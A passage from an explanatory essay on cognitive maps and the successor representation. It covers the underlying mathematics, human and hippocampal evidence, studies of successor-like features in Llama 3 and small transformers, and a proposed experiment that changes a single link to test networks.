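The two views can be combined. Peer, Brunec and colleagues (2021), in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, argue that people have both kinds of representation, that these depend on partly overlapping brain systems, and that they can work together or separately. Houser (2025), in *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain*, also thinks the truth is probably a combination. A person might have a reasonably accurate map of each neighbourhood and a graph of how the neighbourhoods connect. They would then find good shortcuts within a neighbourhood but poor ones between distant parts of the city.

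The mixed view seems the most plausible because it is consistent with both the boundary and object cells, which represent the immediate surroundings, and the errors people make over larger areas. But it is harder to refute, because almost any result fits some mixture. To be useful, it has to predict which representation an animal or network will have in a given environment.

The training task should be a fair guide to whether a network will use vectors. Vectors are useful when the network must head for many goals from many starting points across open ground, including pairs it has never practised. They also save storage. Two coordinates for each of Manhattan's 4,580 intersections come to 9,160 numbers, from which a network could calculate the direction between any of about 10.5 million pairs. If a network trained for such a task has no consistent displacements, it has probably learned its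 routes separately and should fail on unfamiliar pairs.

A graph is enough when the network only has to follow existing connections. Predicting the next legal turn requires information about which streets meet at an intersection, but not the distance to the airport. A family tree has no distances, so language models that answer questions mostly by combining separate links may be using the most suitable method. A graph with approximate lengths and angles can also supply rough shortcuts, which makes it a cognitive map in much of Tolman's sense. A network trained on the wormhole maze ought to fail the displacement test, because a single set of coordinates would give it the wrong route.

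## Successor structure and predictive maps

An animal or a network meets the eighth criterion, successor structure, if its representation of each state reflects how soon and how often every other state is likely to follow. This differs from coordinates, which represent where places lie, and from a graph, which represents which places connect.

The exact version is the successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Let *T*(*s*, *s*′) be the probability that a traveller at *s* will be at *s*′ after one move, given the way it usually chooses its moves (its policy). The matrix *T*² gives the probabilities after two moves, *T*³ after three, and so on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. The successor representation *M* adds everything up:

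*M* = *I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + … = (*I* − γ*T*)⁻¹.

The identity matrix *I* counts the present visit. The second form follows because multiplying the series by *I* − γ*T* cancels every term except *I*. Each entry *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the expected discounted number of visits to *s*′ by a traveller starting at *s*.

The value of a state is the total reward that the traveller can expect from there, discounted in the same way. If *R* lists the reward at each state, then

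*V* = *R* + γ*TR* + γ²*T*²*R* + … = *MR*,

which *Reward Bases* obtains simply by moving the brackets. So an agent that has stored *M* can work out every value with one multiplication, without simulating any journeys.

### Changed rewards and changed paths

Suppose a traveller on the 4×4 grid always walks east from A to B to C, where the journey ends. With γ = 0.5, *M* for these three places is:

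| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the only reward is 8 at C, A has a value of 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the reward moves to B, the same row gives A a value of 0.5 × 8 = 4. The traveller only has to learn where the reward is now, and *M* stays the same.

A changed path is harder to adjust to. Suppose the reward is at C again, but a wall now separates B from C, so a traveller at B has to go south to F, where the journey ends. An experimenter puts the traveller down at B several times, and it learns that B leads to F. B's row is soon correct, but A's row still contains 0.25 for C. The traveller therefore still values A at 2, although the true value is 0 because the reward is out of reach.

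A's row is out of date because of how an agent usually learns *M*. After a move from *s* to *s*′, it updates the row for *s*:

*M*(*s*, :) ← *M*(*s*, :) + η[**1**ₛ + γ*M*(*s*′, :) − *M*(*s*, :)].

Here **1**ₛ is a row with a 1 for *s* and 0 elsewhere, and η is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the old prediction and a new one based on the move just made. A journey that starts at B never changes A's row. If the traveller starts from A again and η = 0.1, the first trip still lowers the entry for C only from 0.25 to 0.225, and halving the error takes seven trips. An agent that stored *T* would need to change only the row for B and could then recompute the rest.

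In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people on this difference, using a design described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*. People first learned two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They then saw shorter sequences that began with the second picture. The researchers had swapped the two rewards in one condition and the two final pictures in the other. Finally, people said which of the original first pictures they preferred, without having seen either since the swap.

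An agent that relied only on *M* would adapt fully to the swapped rewards and not at all to the swapped pictures. One that recomputed everything from single links would adapt equally well to both. The 58 participants adapted to both changes, but more to the swapped rewards, and they took longer to answer after a change in the sequence. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine cached predictions with some recomputation.

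People might instead have an accurate model but learn new links more slowly than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates this alternative, but a second experiment by Momennejad and colleagues makes it less likely. In one condition, only the rewards changed, but a large new reward changed the best choice halfway along the route. This is like a traveller who finds at B that there is now a bigger reward to the south. The traveller has no new links to learn, but A's row is out of date because it is based on going on to C. People had about as much trouble with this as with a changed link, and adapted better to a simple change of reward.

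The brain might also correct its predictions between journeys. During rest, hippocampal cells often replay sequences from earlier trips. Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, simulated a network of spiking neurons that learns *M* in its connections, both from the animal's movements and from replay. Replaying A, B, F after the wall went up could correct A's row without a new trip. How people learn these predictions is unsettled. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, note that researchers have mostly assumed the rule above without testing it, and use reaction times to compare it with rules that also update states visited earlier on the same trip. Under those rules, too, a trip that starts at B would not change A's row.

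### Place cells as predictions

The theory became influential in neuroscience when Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) applied it to place cells in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*. They proposed that a place cell fires according to how soon and how often the animal is likely to visit the cell's place, whereas the usual view is that it encodes where the animal is now. On their account, the population's activity at one location is a row of *M*, and a single cell's firing across all locations is a column.

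In the example, the column for C is 0.25, 0.5, 1. The cell for C starts firing weakly at A and fires more strongly as the traveller approaches, so its field stretches backwards along the route. Researchers had already found this stretching in rats that ran repeatedly in one direction along a track. In an open room where the animal wanders freely, the columns look like ordinary round place fields. When there is a barrier, each field tends to stay on one side, because an animal on the other side takes a while to reach the field's centre.

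The theory also fits some effects of reward. In a ring-shaped water maze, the segment with the hidden platform had the most place field centres, followed by the segment before it. Stachenfeld and colleagues' simulation also produced higher activity near the platform, where the animal lingers. But it predicted larger fields there, while the real ones were about the same size as elsewhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues accept that the theory is incomplete on this point.

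They explain grid cells through the eigenvectors of *M*. An eigenvector of *T* is a pattern of activity *v* over places that *T* only rescales, so *Tv* = μ*v*. Putting this into the series for *M* gives

*Mv* = (1 + γμ + γ²μ² + …)*v* = *v* / (1 − γμ).

So *M* has the same eigenvectors as *T* for any discount factor γ, and changing γ changes only their weights. Patterns that vary slowly across a room have μ near 1. A pattern with μ = 0.9 has 1.7 times the weight of one with μ = 0.1 at γ = 0.5, and 4.8 times at γ = 0.9. One set of patterns can therefore support both short-range and long-range predictions.

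In simple rooms many of these eigenvectors repeat across space, and some resemble the firing of grid cells. Like real grids, they line up with the walls of a square room, differ between the two halves of a trapezoid and break up in a maze of parallel corridors. But in a rectangular room the eigenvectors can have different spacings along the two walls, whereas a real grid's spacing is about the same in every direction. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that an extra constraint, such as non-negative firing, would fix this. Other theories of grid cells rely on the same constraint, so prediction alone doesn't explain the grid pattern.

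### Evidence for and against the theory

Changes in place fields near a barrier are weaker evidence for a predictive map than they first seem. A barrier changes which places the animal can reach next, but it also adds a surface, and boundary vector cells respond to surfaces. If place cells receive input from boundary vector cells, their fields will change near a barrier even if place cells don't encode predictions.

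Separating the two explanations requires changing the connections between places without changing the geometry. *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity* reports such an experiment, and its title states the result. That result is strong evidence against the theory as Stachenfeld and colleagues stated it, because closing a route changes what the animal will do next even if the room looks the same.

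Evidence from people is more favourable. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* reports recordings from single neurons while people saw stimuli in an order based on a pyramid-shaped graph. A sequence could only go back inwards from the pyramid's outer nodes, but it could go three ways from the inner nodes. The successor representation therefore predicts lopsided responses in neurons that prefer an outer node. The 119 such neurons responded differently to the more distant inner and outer nodes while the sequences followed the graph, although the difference was no longer significant in the final phase. However, neurons that linked stimuli seen close together in time might also produce this pattern.

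*Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* moves the theory to the subiculum, proposing that place cells supply the states and subicular cells represent predictions about them. The model learned from the paths of real rodents, which tend to run along walls and sit in corners, and its simulated cells closely resembled cells recorded in the subiculum. This division of roles would explain why place cells don't reflect connectivity. Moving the theory also makes it harder to refute, because a failed prediction in one region has become a reason to look in another. The obvious next step would be to record from the subiculum while repeating the experiment that changed connections but kept the geometry fixed.

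### What the predictions leave out

Whether *M* counts as a map depends partly on what an agent can get out of it. Mathematically, *M* contains the links, because rearranging its definition gives

*T* = (*I* − *M*⁻¹) / γ.

An agent with a perfect copy of *M* could therefore recover *T*, correct the link from B and compute a new *M*. But this requires inverting a matrix, which multiplying *M* by the rewards doesn't do.

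Even then, *T* contains less than the grid's 48-row table. It combines all the moves from a place into one set of probabilities, so it shows that B follows A but not that the traveller gets there by going east. *T* also depends on the policy, so the successor representation reflects where the traveller tends to go, which is often different from where it could go. For example, if the traveller always goes east from A, the entry in *M* from A to E is zero, even though E is one step to the south.

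However, an agent can learn *M* before it has found any reward, then use it as soon as a reward appears. This is enough for latent learning. Rats that explored a maze without food could have stored discounted predictions of where each part leads, then used them to head for the food once they had found it. So latent learning doesn't show that an animal can replan when a path changes.

Houser argues that an animal could acquire spatial knowledge in this way without representing anything inherently spatial, because a place one step away is more likely to come next than a place four steps away. This seems right for many purposes, but *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* argues that theories based on the successor representation don't explain flexible planning. Its model stores which actions link which hidden states, and searches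 these links for a route whenever it receives a goal.

The successor representation is best described as a cache of predictions that serves some of the functions of a map. It relates every place to every other place and can guide an animal to a new goal, so it is much more than a memorised route. But the animal needs something else, such as stored links or replay, to adjust to a blocked path when it has seen the block only from halfway along.

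### Successor structure in Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for the successor representation in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model a random walk of 401 node names from a graph, and it had to predict the next name at each step. The graph had 15 randomly named nodes in three densely connected communities of five, with a few links between communities. Stachenfeld and colleagues had used the same kind of graph to explain brain scans of people who watched similar walks.

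After about 100 steps, Llama's predictions were as good as they could be. Demircan and colleagues plotted the model's activity for each node in two dimensions. The three communities gradually separated over the model's 80 layers, and the later plots resembled one made from *M*. From about layer 20, a linear probe could also identify the bottleneck nodes, which connect one community to another.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and compared its features with several quantities:

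| Quantity | Highest correlation with a feature |
|---|---|
| Successor representation | 0.62 |
| Transition matrix | 0.49 |
| TD error for the successor representation | 0.60 |
| Surprise at the next node, given the transition matrix | 0.18 |

Finally, they switched off the feature in layer 64 that best matched the TD error. The model's accuracy at predicting the next node fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. A perfect predictor would be right only about a quarter of the time, because each node has about four neighbours. The communities also became distorted in the next layer, and later features matched *M* less well.

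The intervention is good evidence that the feature contributes to the prediction. Switching off features that resembled TD errors also did much more harm than switching off unrelated ones in two other tasks, where Llama had to choose actions for rewards or predict another agent's actions. But these results don't establish that Llama learns *M* from TD errors. A feature that responded whenever the walk entered a new community would also correlate with the TD error, because the predictions change most at that point.

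The comparison with surprise is also weaker evidence than it seems. Once an agent has learned that a node's four neighbours are equally likely, each is equally surprising, so the surprise signal is almost constant and could hardly correlate strongly with anything.

### Predictions and traces of the past

A more general difficulty is that *M* summarises how often states occur near each other. An observer can estimate *M*(*s*, *s*′) from a long walk by adding up γᵏ, for each visit to *s*, every time *s*′ appears *k* steps later, then averaging these sums over all visits. The observer doesn't need coordinates, search or any knowledge that the state names refer to places. Word vectors also come from counts of nearby words, which is how a fixed list of them can contain rough coordinates for cities.

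The walk Llama received makes the problem worse. When every link works in both directions, a long random walk has the same statistics forwards and backwards, so the discounted record of what came before a node matches, on average, the discounted prediction of what will come after it. As with the grids of unrelated words, attention could make nodes in the same community look alike by mixing in activity from recent names. Bottleneck nodes would stand out because their recent past more often includes names from two communities. A model that only blended its recent input could therefore have much of the geometry of *M* without predicting more than one step ahead.

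The accurate predictions don't require *M* either. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* examines similar walks, in which a model's activity comes to mirror the graph. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. On a random walk, this always gives a legal step. Disabling these heads substantially reduced the models' accuracy.

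In *Belief or Circuitry*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two competing graphs and found that the model represented both at once, in separate directions of its activity. They conclude that neither copying local transitions nor inferring the overall structure is enough to explain the results. Still, two sets of co-occurrences could also produce a representation of two graphs.

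One-way links would help separate prediction from memory. If the only route is a loop from A to B to C and back to A, A always comes just before B and C just after it. If the code for B is predictive, it should resemble the code for C more than it would if it were a trace of the recent past. Experimenters could run Demircan and colleagues' analysis on such a graph with little extra work.

### Agents that compute in advance

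Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer to reach a goal in many different environments. In each one, it received a record of earlier exploration, including any rewards, followed by its current state, and had to choose the best next move. They then tested it, with its weights fixed, in environments with sensory inputs it had never received.

In 5×5 grids, the network often went straight to the reward after encountering it only once before. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the network took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves. It also learned quickly in tree-shaped mazes with 127 states.

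Fang and Rajan tested whether the network used either of two standard strategies, learning the value of each state or searching for a path when it had to choose. If it had learned values, a probe should be able to read them. In the grid the probe could, but the readings fitted straight-line distance to the goal better than the number of moves. In the tree mazes, the probe worked only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the network from further away. If the network searched for a path, it should need the memories of places along the way, but blocking its attention to those memories did little harm. The memories that mattered most were those near the current state and the goal.

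The network appears to have used a different method for each kind of environment. In the grid, it arranged the places in two dimensions, computed the angle to the goal and moved in that direction. In the tree, it marked the remembered moves that lay on the path between the root and the reward. At decision time, it checked whether its current state was on that path, and if not, it went back towards the root. Only six of the 127 states required a move other than going back towards the root.

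Fang and Rajan conclude that this is neither value-based learning nor planning as researchers usually define them. That is a fair description of the moment of choice, but marking a path step by step outwards from the reward looks a lot like planning done in advance and stored in the network's memories. The marks are also more specialised than *M* because they depend on where the reward is. If the reward moved, the network would need new marks, while an agent with *M* would only need to multiply *M* by the new rewards.

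The grid method would adapt easily to a new goal but not to a new wall, because the angle to the goal doesn't depend on walls. All the grids had the same layout, so training did not require the network to represent links that could change. Both of the network's methods suit the environments it trained on, but neither is a general map of which states lead to which.

### Changing one link

The experiment with people suggests a clean test for networks. The prompt first gives many walks along two one-way chains, A to B to C and M to N to O, with random names in place of the letters. It then gives a few short walks that start at B or N, with the endings swapped so that B leads to O and N leads to C. Neither A nor M appears again until the network is asked where a traveller who starts at A ends up.

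A network that relied on its earlier predictions for A would answer C, while one that combined the current links would answer O. The network should have to answer without writing out any steps.

A control question should check that the network can predict where B now leads. Otherwise, a wrong answer about A might only mean that the network did not learn the change. The experimenter should vary the order of the new walks so that the network can't succeed by giving the most recent ending. A matching test that swaps rewards instead of links would show whether the network has trouble specifically with changed links or with any late correction. Longer chains would increase the distance between the change and the question.

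In a transformer that reads from left to right, the activity at an early token can't change when later text contradicts it. If the network stored a prediction about C at the early appearances of A, that prediction will still be there when the question comes. The computation at the final A can use the old prediction, the new link or both. An experimenter could block attention from the final A to the early appearances of A, or to the new walks from B, and see which affects the answer.

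Existing experiments come close to this test. In one version of a task with rewards, Demircan and colleagues changed the transitions halfway through, and the feature that resembled a TD error responded to the unexpected transitions. But every round restarted from the first state, so Llama could relearn the whole path from experience, as an agent with only *M* could. Fang and Rajan's main experiments kept each environment fixed while the network was in it. CogEval did change a route and ask about the lobby in its detour questions, but a wrong answer could come from either an outdated prediction or a failed search, and we can't tell which from the scores.

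A network that answered O under these conditions could not be relying only on its old predictions for A. A network that answered correctly for B but still answered C for A would have the characteristic weakness of a successor representation. That would be much better evidence for the theory than a resemblance between the network's activity and *M*.
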